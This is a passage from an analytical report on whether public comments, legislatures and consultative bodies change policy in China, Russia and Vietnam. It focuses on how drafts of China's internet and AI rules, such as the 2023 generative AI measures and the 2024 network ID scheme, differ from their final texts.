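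However, the number of comments is not a very good measure of public opinion. While the draft was open for comment, Fisman, Li and Miao ran an experiment in which they showed randomly chosen participants one-minute videos about it from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Among people who saw no video, 11.4 per cent chose to send the government a comment suggesting revisions. A critical video raised that share by 6.6 percentage points, and a nationalist one lowered it by 4.8. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers told participants how earlier respondents had viewed critics of the law, and the nationalist videos no longer had a detectable effect on whether people commented.

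So people's willingness to object depended partly on how they thought others would judge them. Nationalist videos on the subject seemed far more common than critical ones at the time, so the official total may understate the opposition. But a campaign can also raise a total quickly, as in the United States, where groups organise mass comments on federal rules.

Fisman and his co-authors also cite the study of sixteen bodies as evidence that Chinese rule-making responds to critical comments, although that study measured only the replies.

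### Evidence from elsewhere

Quantitative research that covers other non-democratic states often examines something other than whether public comments change policy. *The Engaged Dictator*, by Bächtiger and Beismann, uses worldwide data from the Varieties of Democracy project, which measures features of political systems, to test whether deliberative institutions help autocracies survive. A regime might last longer because consultation improves its policies or because it makes people feel included, and survival alone does not show which. An experiment in Vietnam has looked at whether firms comply better with rules on which they were consulted, but better compliance would not show that the firms had changed the rules.

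Research on compliance in China's provinces has a similar limit. Almendron's *China's top priorities*, a republished article by a co-author of *China's Governance Puzzle*, describes two decades of provincial data on consultation and compliance. It reports that consultation helps local leaders choose policies that are easier to adopt and enforce. This could happen because officials amend bad drafts, or because they learn which proposals to avoid before publishing anything. Provinces that consult more may also be better governed in other ways.

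Findings about how comments change policy are almost entirely about China and should not be applied to Russia or Saudi Arabia without separate evidence.

### When comments matter

Comments seem most likely to change policy when the state has not settled its own position. Ministries were divided over health reform, and the government was still working out what a charitable organisation was when it first drafted the Charity Law. Teets describes the government as learning about a sector it barely knew. In such cases, commenters can supply an argument that some official wants to use, or a fact that no official has.

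Commenters also have more influence when the government needs them. The health reform Kornreich studied favoured people who would have to implement it, and the charity drafts favoured experts with connections. In the sixteen-body study, however, commenters who mentioned their expertise gained nothing by it. But claiming expertise in a short online comment is different from being an expert whom officials already know and call, so the advantage may come more from the relationship than from the knowledge.

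Large numbers of comments probably help most with removing text from a draft. The Public Security law is the clearest example, because officials could satisfy a crowd by deleting two vague phrases and substituting narrower ones. By contrast, somebody has to write a new right or technical scheme, and in the charity case the borrowed articles came from a specialist forum. The pattern is similar in the United States, where changes to rules after comment are often "subtractive rather than innovative or additive", according to the political scientist William West, whom the Hong Kong study quotes. The hypothesis about large numbers rests on a handful of cases, and nobody has tested it across a large sample of Chinese rules.

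Public comments are less likely to influence policy on politically sensitive subjects, but they still can. The Ministry of Public Security had abandoned its comment page by 2021, yet in 2023 the legislature opened a policing law to comment and then rewrote the law's most contested clause. The critics asked for clearer wording, though, and did not challenge the police's power to detain people without trial.

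### The bodies that publish nothing

Any general estimate of responsiveness in China is limited because researchers can study only what agencies choose to reveal. Sixteen of the audited bodies, or 28 per cent, published comments and replies. They replied in 49 per cent of their 1,233 consultations and took a position on the comments in 31 per cent. They agreed with all or most comments in about 275 consultations, which is 72 per cent of those with a stated position but only 22 per cent of the total. The 22 per cent figure is a better guide to how often a commenter would see a favourable answer, even from the most open bodies.

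Balla and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, reasonably assuming that agencies that publish replies are also the most responsive. That probably holds for replies but may not hold for policy change. An agency can revise a rule after reading comments without publishing any replies, or it may publish polite replies instead of changing anything. Agencies may also disclose more when the results make them look good. The famous cases are unrepresentative too, because scholars study them for their large number of comments, while more than half of the consultations with a known total in the sixteen-body study drew seven comments or fewer.

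The 58 audited bodies did not include the CAC, which would not have made the sample of sixteen anyway because it keeps comments private.

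## Consultative bodies and legislatures without free elections

A comment period in China usually closes after about a month. Assemblies and advisory bodies sit for years, and their members can raise a subject again at the next session, so they might influence policy more than the public does. Research from China and Russia shows that bills often change while a legislature is considering them, and suggests that much of the pressure to change them comes from inside the government.

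### What the bodies can do

China's National People's Congress (NPC) has nearly 3,000 delegates, who meet in full once a year. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a Standing Committee of around 170 members passes the vast majority of national laws and can also ratify treaties and appoint or remove many senior officials. NPC Observer considers "rubber stamp" a fair description of the full congress, which has never voted down a proposal. The Standing Committee has more influence. NPC Observer's founder, Changhao Wei, told Table.Media that the committee approves almost every bill but occasionally shelves a controversial one for good, and that bills sometimes change drastically before the vote.

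Citizens can also ask the Standing Committee to check whether a lower-level rule conflicts with national law. Changhao (2026) reports that citizens and organisations made a record 6,705 requests in 2025. The committee's legal staff published 11 cases in which a rule had failed the check. In November 2025, for example, Shanghai repealed a rule denying permanent household registration to people with a criminal record after citizens challenged it. Outsiders can rarely trace a changed rule back to a request this clearly. But the staff chose which cases to publish, and the procedure does little for someone who objects to the national law itself.

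The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) cannot pass laws. The authorities select its members, who include scientists, company founders and other prominent people. Members attend the annual session of the National People's Congress (NPC) but cannot vote there. They also submit proposals, and government bodies reply to them. The agenda for the CPPCC's March 2026 session included a report on how officials had handled the previous year's proposals, according to City News Service (2026).

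Vietnam's National Assembly has been more willing to reject government proposals. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) describes the assembly of 2007 to 2011, which had 493 delegates. Voters had only 1.5 to 2 candidates for each seat, and election boards under provincial Party committees organised the contests. Delegates could comment on bills, and the assembly's Standing Committee passed the comments to the drafters. Delegates could also question ministers twice a year. In June 2010 the assembly rejected a $56 billion high-speed railway sponsored by the prime minister, with 42 per cent of delegates against and 38 per cent in favour. It had never before rejected a measure sponsored by the prime minister or president.

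Russia's State Duma, the lower house of parliament, can debate, amend and reject bills. In 1997 it voted down a government bill on assistance for drunk citizens, with only 32 per cent of deputies in favour. Such defeats have become very rare since United Russia, the party that supports Vladimir Putin, came to dominate the chamber. In January 2020 Putin promised that constitutional changes would increase the Duma's importance. The political scientist Ben Noble, writing for the Russian affairs website Ridl, judged that the final amendments, if anything, weakened the Duma relative to the president.

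Russia also has a Public Chamber, created by a 2005 law to represent civil society. The president appoints some of its members. The Chamber can review bills and issue nonbinding opinions. The research on Russian bills discussed below concerns the Duma, so it does not show whether the Chamber's opinions have any effect.

### Why rulers keep them

Political scientists have three main explanations for why rulers keep legislatures they could overrule. The co-optation explanation is that rulers hand out seats to win the loyalty of potential opponents. The information explanation is that delegates tell rulers about problems and grievances that officials would prefer to hide. The bargaining explanation is that ministries and agencies use the legislature to continue arguments within the government that they lost or were left out of.

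These explanations have different implications for outsiders. If co-optation is the main purpose, members should benefit even if their proposals go nowhere. If rulers mainly want information, delegates should be most candid when few people are watching. If agencies are bargaining, bills should change most when many agencies have something at stake, and an outside proposal will do best when an agency also wants it. More than one explanation can apply to the same body.

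### What members gain

Truex reported in 2014 that more than 500 deputies to China's National People's Congress were chief executives of companies. He compared companies represented in the 2008 to 2012 congress with other Chinese companies, weighted to resemble them on financial measures from before that congress began. Represented companies gained an additional 1.5 percentage points in returns and 3 to 4 percentage points in operating profit margin in a given year.

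We would expect these gains if rulers use seats to reward business leaders. Truex attributes them mainly to the reputation that comes with the position, and not necessarily to formal influence over policy. But the comparison's weighting can only account for characteristics that a researcher can measure, and officials may choose well-connected executives whose companies would have prospered anyway. If Truex is right, a technology executive has a good reason to sit in the NPC even if the government ignores all of the executive's proposals.

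### Delegates in public view

The best experimental evidence comes from Vietnam. In 2010, Malesky, Schuler and Tran worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, to publicise the work of 144 randomly chosen National Assembly delegates. Each delegate got a web page with a profile and, once the assembly met, transcripts of their speeches and questions. The newspaper also updated a scorecard daily, showing how many contributions the delegate had made and how many criticised government policy. The researchers compared how the behaviour of these delegates and of 318 others without pages had changed since earlier sessions.

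On average, publicity had no effect on how much delegates spoke or how critical they were. Some delegates with pages became more active, but as many became less so. Where more people had internet access, with a subscription rate of about 8 per cent, as in Vietnam's two largest cities, delegates with pages asked significantly fewer questions and criticised ministers directly over 12 per cent less than the comparison group did.

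Delegates with pages were also 10 per cent less likely to win re-election in 2011. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages. Instead, officials had been less likely to renominate these delegates, or had placed them in harder-to-win districts.

The evidence for timidity is fairly weak because it depends on a small number of delegates. Internet subscription rates averaged under 1.5 per cent across the delegates' provinces, so few places came close to the level at which the researchers found the effect. The researchers call these findings "more speculative". *Sunshine works*, Anderson's World Bank comment on the experiment, disputes their conclusion. The re-election result does not depend on internet access, and it is harder to explain if leaders were indifferent to what the public saw.

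If the researchers are right, leaders tolerate criticism that reaches them quietly but punish delegates when it becomes too visible, which fits both the information and the co-optation explanations. Reformers therefore face a trade-off, because publishing what delegates say helps outsiders judge whether anyone listened but may also make delegates less willing to say anything useful.

The information that delegates provide does not necessarily change the law. Before the experiment, only about a third of delegates spoke at all, and only a third of those criticised top leaders. Delegates asked ministers 1,260 questions between 2007 and 2011 but mentioned specific legislation in only 197, usually to hold a minister to account rather than to suggest an amendment.

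### Who changes the bills

*Authoritarian Amendments* (Noble, 2020) examines why Russian government bills change in a legislature that rarely opposes the government. According to his summary for The Conversation, Noble compared the original and final texts of 837 bills that the president or government submitted and that became law between 2008 and 2013, and found that most had changed. One bill on aircraft registration grew from two pages in June 2013 to 65 pages by October, and by then it covered complex details of tax law.

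Noble's statistical analysis and case studies both pointed to disputes within the executive as the source of changes to bills, which could occur even when deputies were completely loyal. Ministers sometimes rushed a bill into the Duma before they had finished negotiating. Others learned what was in a bill only when it reached the Duma, because their colleagues had excluded them from earlier discussions, and challenged it there.

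Some bills also failed because of disputes of this kind. Dmitry Medvedev's proposal to change how Russians elect the Duma, made after mass protests in December 2011, gave way to a rival bill that Putin introduced in March 2013. According to Russian media, the two bills reflected a disagreement between senior officials in the presidential administration. Most of the 39 executive bills that failed between 2008 and 2013 did so because the government had moved their contents into other bills or replaced them with broader ones.

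However, deputies sometimes influence legislation. Other research on the Duma finds that amendments to government bills are often substantial, and that the leadership rewards loyal members by supporting their legislative proposals. This is evidence for co-optation, but the benefits go mostly to members of United Russia.

The evidence from China is similar, though researchers disagree about it. One study used software to compare the original and final texts of 167 bills that the NPC or its Standing Committee passed between 2008 and 2022, and found a moderately high level of amendment. Bills changed more when more ministries and provinces were involved in the legislative process. The results did not confirm that public opinion had any influence. The sample left out 200 bills from packages of minor revisions, which usually change very little, so the average Chinese bill probably changes less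 than these did.

Another comparison, of 133 bills enacted between 2008 and 2023, found nearly the opposite. It measured the smallest number of edits needed to turn each bill into the final law. Bills changed more when they had attracted Party or public attention, and less when authority was divided among many agencies. The two studies cover heavily overlapping periods, so they probably disagree because they measured different things and included different bills. It therefore remains unsettled whether agencies influence bills and whether the public does.

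The NPC has reversed changes that the State Council made to bills, which is evidence that the NPC stage matters. For some bills, outsiders can find these reversals by comparing three texts: a draft that the State Council publishes, the version that reaches the legislature, and the final law. Of 45 such bills from 2008 to 2023, 40 had at least one reversal. There were 158 reversals in total, most often in bills on health, safety and the environment, and almost none in tax bills. The State Council published early drafts of only about half of the bills it sponsored, and was less likely to do so for bills on foreign affairs and security.

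China's Anti-Monopoly Law of 2007 shows how an agency can win at this stage. The Ministry of Commerce wanted the law to cover every industry, but state-owned companies and industry regulators persuaded the State Council to exempt regulated industries. Once the bill reached the legislature, the ministry and its academic allies reopened the argument there and in the media, and the exemption disappeared. The environment ministry used similar tactics before the 2014 revision of the Environmental Protection Law, publishing a detailed critique of a weak draft and rallying experts and civil society groups against it. That draft came from one of the legislature's own committees, so the legislature can be a party to these disputes as well as the place where agencies settle them.

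Bargaining among agencies best explains why bills change in Russia, and it is a plausible explanation for China. Neither country's evidence covers the rules that matter most for AI. In China those are mostly departmental rules, which agencies settle among themselves without the NPC.

### AI proposals in China

NPC delegates can raise a subject through a "bill" or a "suggestion." A bill asks the legislature to act and needs the support of a whole delegation or at least 30 delegates (Changhao 2025, *May 2025*). A suggestion usually goes to a government agency and needs only one signature.

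Delegates submitted 269 bills in March 2025 and 226 in March 2026, the fewest in at least two decades. Changhao tentatively attributes the drop to officials screening proposals more carefully. Since 2020 the Standing Committee has arranged for government bodies to brief delegates on their priorities before delegates submit anything, and delegations check submissions against political and quality standards. An AI proposal that an agency dislikes may therefore never become public, which would make the surviving proposals look more influential than they are.

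The clearest AI example is a proposal for a comprehensive AI law. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the official newspaper Legal Daily reported on its front page on 17 June 2025 that several NPC delegates had called for one. NPC committees report at the end of each year on what should happen to delegates' bills. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful update on the AI law in the 2025 reports.

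The Standing Committee promised in March 2025 to research AI legislation. In March 2026, China Daily reported that it planned "further research". When a spokesperson previewed that year's legislative plan in April, the bills he named did not include an AI law, though he did not list the backup projects. The delegates may have helped keep the idea under discussion, but there is no sign that they brought a law closer.

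Related proposals fared no better. In 2025 the delegation from Yunnan province proposed a law on cross-border data flows, and another group of delegates proposed one on data resources. The National Data Administration preferred to rely on existing policies, and the committee handling the proposals agreed with it both times. By contrast, when delegates proposed changes to the law on farm machinery, the agriculture ministry supported them, and the committee handling that proposal promised to push for them. In these cases, at least, the committees sided with the agencies.

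AI did enter a national law that year, when the Standing Committee passed an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes its provisions on AI research, ethics and risk monitoring. Delegates and CPPCC members had called for legal safeguards on AI in March, but the Standing Committee had also received 162 public comments on the amendment, and Xinhua did not identify who had proposed the AI provisions. A spokesperson said only that the amendment addressed "new developments and challenges", according to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025).

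Timing can also make a delegate look influential. On 10 March, *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) reported that Zhong Zheng, an NPC delegate from the appliance maker Midea, wanted better laws against fake content generated by AI. The CAC published rules on labelling AI-generated content later that week, but it had released the draft the previous September, so Zhong's appeal cannot be why the rules exist.

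Technology executives often use the CPPCC to make proposals about AI. In March 2026 Qi Xiangdong, a member who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, told China Electronics News (2026) that AI needed "safety guardrails" from the start. He called for special protection for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, and described the system his company had developed to provide it. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, asked in a CPPCC proposal for national planning of the computing power that runs trained AI models, according to Yicai's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*. These proposals may be sensible, but they also promote their sponsors' companies, which fits Truex's finding that the benefit of a seat comes mainly from reputation.

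*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) reports that AI safety entered China's main planning document for the first time at the March 2026 meetings. Delegates and advisers probably had little to do with this, because the Party had issued its recommendations for the plan before they met. There is no public evidence that any of these executives' or delegates' proposals changed a national AI rule.

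Local governments publish some of their replies to proposals, which show what officials count as success. In 2025 a member of Shanghai's municipal consultative conference proposed using AI for public legal education to improve the business environment. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's reply, *对市政协十四届三次会议第0440号提案的答复* (2025), is marked "resolved or adopted". In it the bureau described several projects that were already running, including a digital presenter and an AI question service, and promised to explore others.

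A year later, a deputy to the people's congress of Putuo, a district of Shanghai, suggested making the district a model for AI and safety. Shanghai Putuo District Data Bureau's *对区十七届人大八次会议第034号代表建议的会办意见* (2026) is also marked as resolved and adopted. The bureau promised to promote AI security tools, run pilot projects with companies and universities, and attract skilled workers, but gave no deadlines or budget. Both bureaus agreed, but neither named a rule it had changed or would change as a result.

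## Drafts and final texts of China's internet and AI rules

Comparing the public draft with the final text is the best available way to test whether objections change the departmental rules that govern most of China's internet and AI industry.

### Twenty-five CAC rules

Brussee made the most systematic comparison of drafts and final texts. He collected the rules and lesser regulatory documents that the CAC issued under its state name between 2014, when the State Council put the agency in charge of online content, and the end of 2023. He could match 25 of the 49 final documents with a published draft. He scored each pair with Jaccard and cosine similarity, which measure shared vocabulary, so a lower score means more change.

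Brussee tested four hypotheses about when a text changes between draft and final version. He expected more change on subjects where the CAC had no strong view, on subjects the public argued about, and on new technologies. He expected the number of agencies involved to matter little, because earlier research had described the CAC as powerful enough to override the others.

He classified the documents by hand. He rated the CAC's preferences as strong on subjects close to national security or to the agency's own powers, moderate where security competes with economic or geopolitical interests, and weak where a rule mainly concerns businesses and their customers. Because the CAC does not publish the comments it receives, he rated public contention by assuming what citizens care about. He classified eight of the 25 documents as novel, based on signs such as a "provisional" or "trial" label or a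 technology that no earlier rule had covered.

| Topic | CAC's own preferences | Public contention | Change from draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection, including personal data | Weak | High | More |
| AI and algorithms | Moderate | High | More |
| Data exports | Moderate | Low | More |
| Online content | Strong | High | Less |
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Strong | Low | Less |
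| The CAC's own procedures | Strong | Low | Less |

Rules tended to change more between draft and final text when the CAC's preferences were weaker. Where Brussee rated those preferences weak, the median Jaccard score was 0.53, which means the draft and final text shared only about half of their combined vocabulary. Where he rated them strong, the median was 0.78. Cosine similarity showed the same pattern.

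The number of agencies mattered more than Brussee had expected. Documents with more signatories tended to change more between draft and final text. The correlation between the number of signatories and the similarity of the two texts was −0.25 for Jaccard similarity and −0.38 for cosine similarity, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The exception was the 2022 Cybersecurity Review Measures, which hardly changed despite having 13 signatories. Brussee suggests that the subject was too close to national security to leave room for changes, and he finds a much stronger relationship without that document.

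His explanation is plausible, but dropping the one case that breaks a pattern nearly always makes the pattern look stronger. With 25 pairs, a correlation has to reach about −0.40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and neither of the full-sample figures does. The evidence that other agencies can influence the CAC is suggestive, and the generative AI case below supports this more strongly than the correlations do.

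Public contention made no clear difference overall to how much rules changed between draft and final text, but this varied by subject. Online content rules, which are among the most contested in China, barely changed. There were larger changes to personal data rules, where disputes are mostly between customers and companies. Brussee concludes that contention aimed at the state itself has no visible effect. Novelty made no difference either, as the scores for new and established subjects were almost identical.

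Brussee does not claim to have found causes. Twenty-five documents are too few to separate factors that tend to occur together. For example, an AI rule may have many signatories because its subject involves a trade-off between security and economic growth. Private talks during the comment period could also explain some of the changes. He found no sign that the CAC's consultations had become more meaningful since it began holding them systematically in 2019.

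### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. The final version appeared on 13 July, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called an unusually quick turnaround. The draft was also the second most heavily amended in Brussee's set. Stanford's DigiChina project ran a forum on the draft, and none of the ten experts who contributed explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul.

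The table compares the main clauses in English. The draft text is from Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Translation*, and the final text is from Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; research and use that do not serve the public are expressly exempt |
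| Outputs | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | All services to the public, before launch | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
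| Prohibited output | Providers prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers act promptly to stop and remove it, retrain the model, and report to the authorities |
| Real names | Providers require users' real identities | No such clause; providers sign service agreements with registered users |
| Profiling | Providers may not profile users from their inputs and usage | No such ban |
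| Over-reliance and addiction | Providers protect all users | Providers protect minors |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | No fine; warnings, orders to correct, and suspension of service |

Of the critics' published requests, the one about security assessments matches the final text most closely. The draft treated every generative AI service for the public as capable of swaying public opinion. Seven Chinese scholars, whose proposal Sun and Zeng describe in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, wanted the CAC to assess only services that had this capacity, and the final text has the same limit. The concession may be small in practice, since a popular chatbot would probably still need an assessment. By 4 September 2023, 11 companies had reportedly completed algorithm filings and received approval to offer their services to the public.

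Critics found the requirement for true outputs the hardest clause to defend. Brussee repeats the legal translator Jeremy Daum's example of a dragon drawing, which is false as zoology but accurate as folklore, so nobody can judge in advance whether it is "true". Industry representatives and lawyers also doubted that any developer could guarantee the accuracy of training data collected from the open internet.

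The CAC replaced both guarantees with a duty to take effective measures, so it judges providers on their efforts instead of on every result. In *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence'*, Cai and Zhu (2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, attribute this change directly to the criticism. They had complained in their own published commentary that the draft put nearly all the responsibility on providers and none on users. The final text introduced service agreements, through which providers can pass some of the risk to users. Another firm, Han Kun (2023), had published suggestions for dealing with the practical problems it saw in the draft.

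The change in scope, which Brussee treats as the most important part of the U-turn, may be smaller than it looks. In the common English translation, the draft covers research and development as well as services to the public. Sun and Zeng call that translation misleading and read the Chinese as covering only people who develop or use these products and also offer a service to the public, which would have excluded purely internal research from the start. On their reading, the CAC mostly clarified a badly worded clause. The clarification still mattered to companies, because the draft did not define "the public", and a firm that licensed a model for its own staff could not tell whether the rule applied.

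The CAC did not loosen the rules on political content. The final text still requires outputs to reflect "core socialist values", and it adds harming national security and damaging the country's image to the list of forbidden material. Other provisions also became stricter. The CAC can now ask other bodies to block foreign services that break Chinese rules. Providers must give technical and data support during inspections, whereas the draft asked only for descriptions.

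Some deletions removed protections for users. The final text dropped the ban on profiling, which Sun and Zeng think gave providers more freedom to exploit what users type, and its clause on addiction no longer covered adults. The Library of Congress's *China* (2023) records that the real-name clause was also deleted, but this may have done little for privacy because the Cybersecurity Law already required real-name registration for many online services. Companies had complained about strict duties, including these, though nobody seems to have asked for weaker user protection as such.

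Sun and Zeng's follow-up, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, names companies and research institutes whose views seem to have counted. The companies include Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and the institutes are attached to state bodies such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That ministry also co-signed the final measures, as did the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology could therefore object to the draft twice, through its researchers and then as a signatory.

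The dates help a little in choosing between explanations. The CAC approved the measures internally on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, point out that the measures were published a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged the big technology companies. Li's remarks cannot explain changes the CAC had already accepted in May, though the remarks and those changes may reflect the same shift in mood about the economy. The other six agencies could still have altered the text in the seven weeks between approval and publication.

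Brussee thinks companies probably persuaded officials by arguing that falling behind the United States in generative AI would also be a security risk for China. This would explain why the CAC, which has a reputation for caring only about control, gave way so quickly. The CAC also kept the means of control. A technical standards committee under it went on to draft detailed requirements for training models and for testing them with simulated attacks. The government called the measures "interim", which makes them easier to revise.

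### The Cybersecurity Law and the E-Commerce Law

The 2023 reversal surprised scholars partly because earlier work had found the opposite. *Consultative Authoritarianism* (2017), by Jinting Deng and Pinxin Liu, compared how the authorities drafted two internet laws and argued that little room for revision remains once a draft is public.

According to Brussee's summary, drafters of the Cybersecurity Law considered few opposing views, partly because Party leaders regarded its basic principles as non-negotiable. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) pushed aside other government departments whose interests directly contradicted its own. On the E-Commerce Law, internet companies sent reports straight to the leadership, won its support, and got their existing practices into the draft.

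Outside comments on the Cybersecurity Law support the first half of this comparison. Human Rights Watch (2015) urged the legislature to scrap provisions requiring companies to censor content, register users' real names, store data in China and help with surveillance. Foreign companies worried about discrimination against their technology. Covington's *China Releases Second Draft of Cybersecurity Law* (2016) reported that the second draft, published in July 2016, contained significant changes but kept many of the provisions that had alarmed these companies.

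Business associations from Asia, Australia, Europe, the United States and Mexico jointly wrote to Beijing to object to the draft Cybersecurity Law's security reviews and its rules on keeping data in the country. Chinese officials answered that such rules were necessary against threats like terrorism, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Business groups slam China's draft cybersecurity rules*. The law took effect in June 2017, and Article 24 requires real-name registration.

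The same law has since become harsher. A draft amendment of March 2025 raised fines and added a higher tier for violations with severe consequences. Mayer Brown (2025) compared it with the final text and found that the legislature had kept these increases and expanded them. The public comments on the amendment, whatever they said, did not reduce the penalties.

Deng and Liu's conclusion that drafts barely change fits the subjects on which the CAC has strong views and Brussee's scores for cybersecurity, but not generative AI. Brussee's method would miss the companies' success on the E-Commerce Law because that success came before the public saw a draft, as did Tencent's with "deep synthesis".

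### Online games

The fastest retreat from a Chinese technology draft was by a different regulator, the National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses video games. On 22 December 2023 it published draft rules to limit players' time and spending on online games. The draft came without warning to investors and cut the industry's value by about $80 billion, according to Fortune (2023).

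The regulator changed its tone over the weekend. On Monday it approved 105 new games and declared its full support for the industry, Fortune reported, and by Wednesday shares in Tencent and NetEase had recovered part of their losses. In early January, the authorities reportedly removed an official responsible for the sector (Lim, 2024, *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games*). The comment period ended on 22 January. The next morning, the draft's page on the regulator's website no longer worked (Asia Financial, *Tencent Leads China Shares up as Gaming Body Drops New Rules*).

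Sports Illustrated's *China seems to have scrapped planned gacha game regulations after backlash* makes clear that the withdrawal is inferred from the missing page, since the government never announced that it had cancelled the rules. ("Gacha" games sell players random prizes.) The inference is reasonable, given the official's reported removal and the reassuring statements before it.

The retreat began three days into a month-long consultation, so written comments can have played little part in starting it. Share prices gave leaders an immediate estimate of what the draft would cost, which officials could not censor or ignore. The speed of the retreat also suggests that senior leaders had not expected the draft or had not understood its likely effect. If so, investors got what they wanted more because leaders discovered what one of their own agencies had done than because the government listened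 to the public.

### The national network identity scheme

Seven months later, on 26 July 2024, the Ministry of Public Security and the CAC proposed a national online identity service. Users would register through a government app with their identity card and a face scan. They would receive a "web number" and a "web certificate", which they could use to prove their identity to websites without giving each one their personal details. Officials argued that this would reduce leaks, because companies would hold less data.

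Critics saw the online ID as a tool for tracking people across the whole internet. *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate*, an article in the newsletter The East is Read, translates an essay by Zhao Hong, a law professor at Peking University. Zhao argued that an individual has fewer ways to resist the state than to resist a company, and that heavy official promotion would turn a voluntary certificate into a licence to go online. A researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security replied in a Xinhua interview that the service was entirely voluntary and that existing ways of proving identity would remain. Zhao's original essay disappeared from the Chinese internet while the newsletter's editors were preparing their translation.

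Other critics fared worse. *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a statement by the human rights organisations CHRD and ARTICLE 19, reports that the social media platform Weibo suspended the account of a Tsinghua University law professor who had criticised the plan, permanently suspended a philosophy professor's account, and blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID". More than 80 apps, including WeChat and the shopping site Taobao, began trials of the system within days of the draft's release, while the government was still inviting opinions on it.

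The ministry approved the measures in February 2025. Six agencies issued them that May, and they took effect on 15 July. The service remained voluntary, and according to Biometric Update, platforms may not discriminate against people who use other credentials. This protection addresses Zhao's main worry, at least formally. *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025) presents the regulation as a way to support the digital economy and protect personal information, which is how officials had defended it from the start. By the time of adoption, the app had been downloaded more than 16 million times.

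The opening articles show how co-signing agencies can change a text. The 2024 draft required six departments to promote and supervise the service in their own fields: civil affairs, culture and tourism, broadcasting, health, railways and the post. The final measures name only the first four, which co-signed them with the police ministry and the CAC. This change probably reflects a division of labour within the government, and it does not address the public's objections.

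This case fits Brussee's finding about contention aimed at the state. Critics attracted enough attention that the government published a reply, and the final rule contains a useful safeguard. But the government kept the scheme, and critics who questioned its purpose lost the means to keep arguing.

### AI companions

The CAC drafted the rules on human-like AI companions in December 2025, and they took effect in July 2026. The final text appeared 75 days after comments closed, compared with 64 days for the generative AI measures in 2023. The CAC seems to have settled into a routine for making AI rules, with a month of comments on its own draft and then about ten weeks to finish the text and collect signatures.

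Under Brussee's classification, this is an AI rule with five signatories, so he would expect the text to have changed a fair amount, whether commenters or the four departments that signed later asked for the changes.

### Rule-making in 2026

China still had no single comprehensive AI law in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026), and a preview of the legislature's plan in April did not name one. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) translates a full draft that legal academics at several Chinese universities published in March 2024 and labelled a "draft for suggestions from scholars". The draft has no legal status, but if the government does write a law, drafts like this are one way for outsiders to shape it before any official consultation begins.

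Agencies also keep issuing narrower rules. In June 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry completed measures on assessing the security risks of network data. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* compares them with the December 2025 draft and reads the changes as a deliberate signal to the market. The US Information Technology Office, a trade group for American technology firms in China, said the final text included some of its recommendations, mainly on matching the rules to higher-level laws and making them more practical (USITO's *CAC, MIIT and MPS Jointly Released Measures on Network Data Security Risk* (2026)). Trade groups have a motive to tell members that lobbying works, but this claim is fairly believable because it is modest and concerns technical changes.

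In July the CAC published a draft revision of the State Council's rules on internet information services. According to Mok (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, the draft would require providers to verify users' account information continuously. Three years earlier, the CAC had dropped a real-name clause from the generative AI measures. The new draft suggests that the CAC still supported real-name requirements and dropped the clause because it decided those measures didn't need to include it.

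The most consequential recent draft covers export controls. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists the criteria for large models. They include at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a place in the world's top ten in assessments that the draft does not identify.

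The controls would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through apps and other online services, and would not cover technology that developers have already released openly. Researchers at large Chinese AI laboratories have reportedly asked whether the rules would apply to training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. Narrow, practical questions like this have got results before. Comments closed on 15 November, but a separate duty to register certain technology transfers had already taken effect on 16 October, and it covers deals already under way.

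On 26 November the National Data Administration invited comments on a draft policy with 12 measures on data for AI. Xinhua reports that it would apply China's system of data property rights to AI training, encourage companies to pay for data, clarify who is liable when data is transferred, and require AI firms to control the risks of their outputs. If Brussee's pattern holds, this draft should change more than the export controls, because it mainly divides rights and costs among businesses, while they guard technology that the state wants to keep. Neither comes from the CAC, though, so both would test whether the pattern applies to other agencies.

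### Whose objections counted

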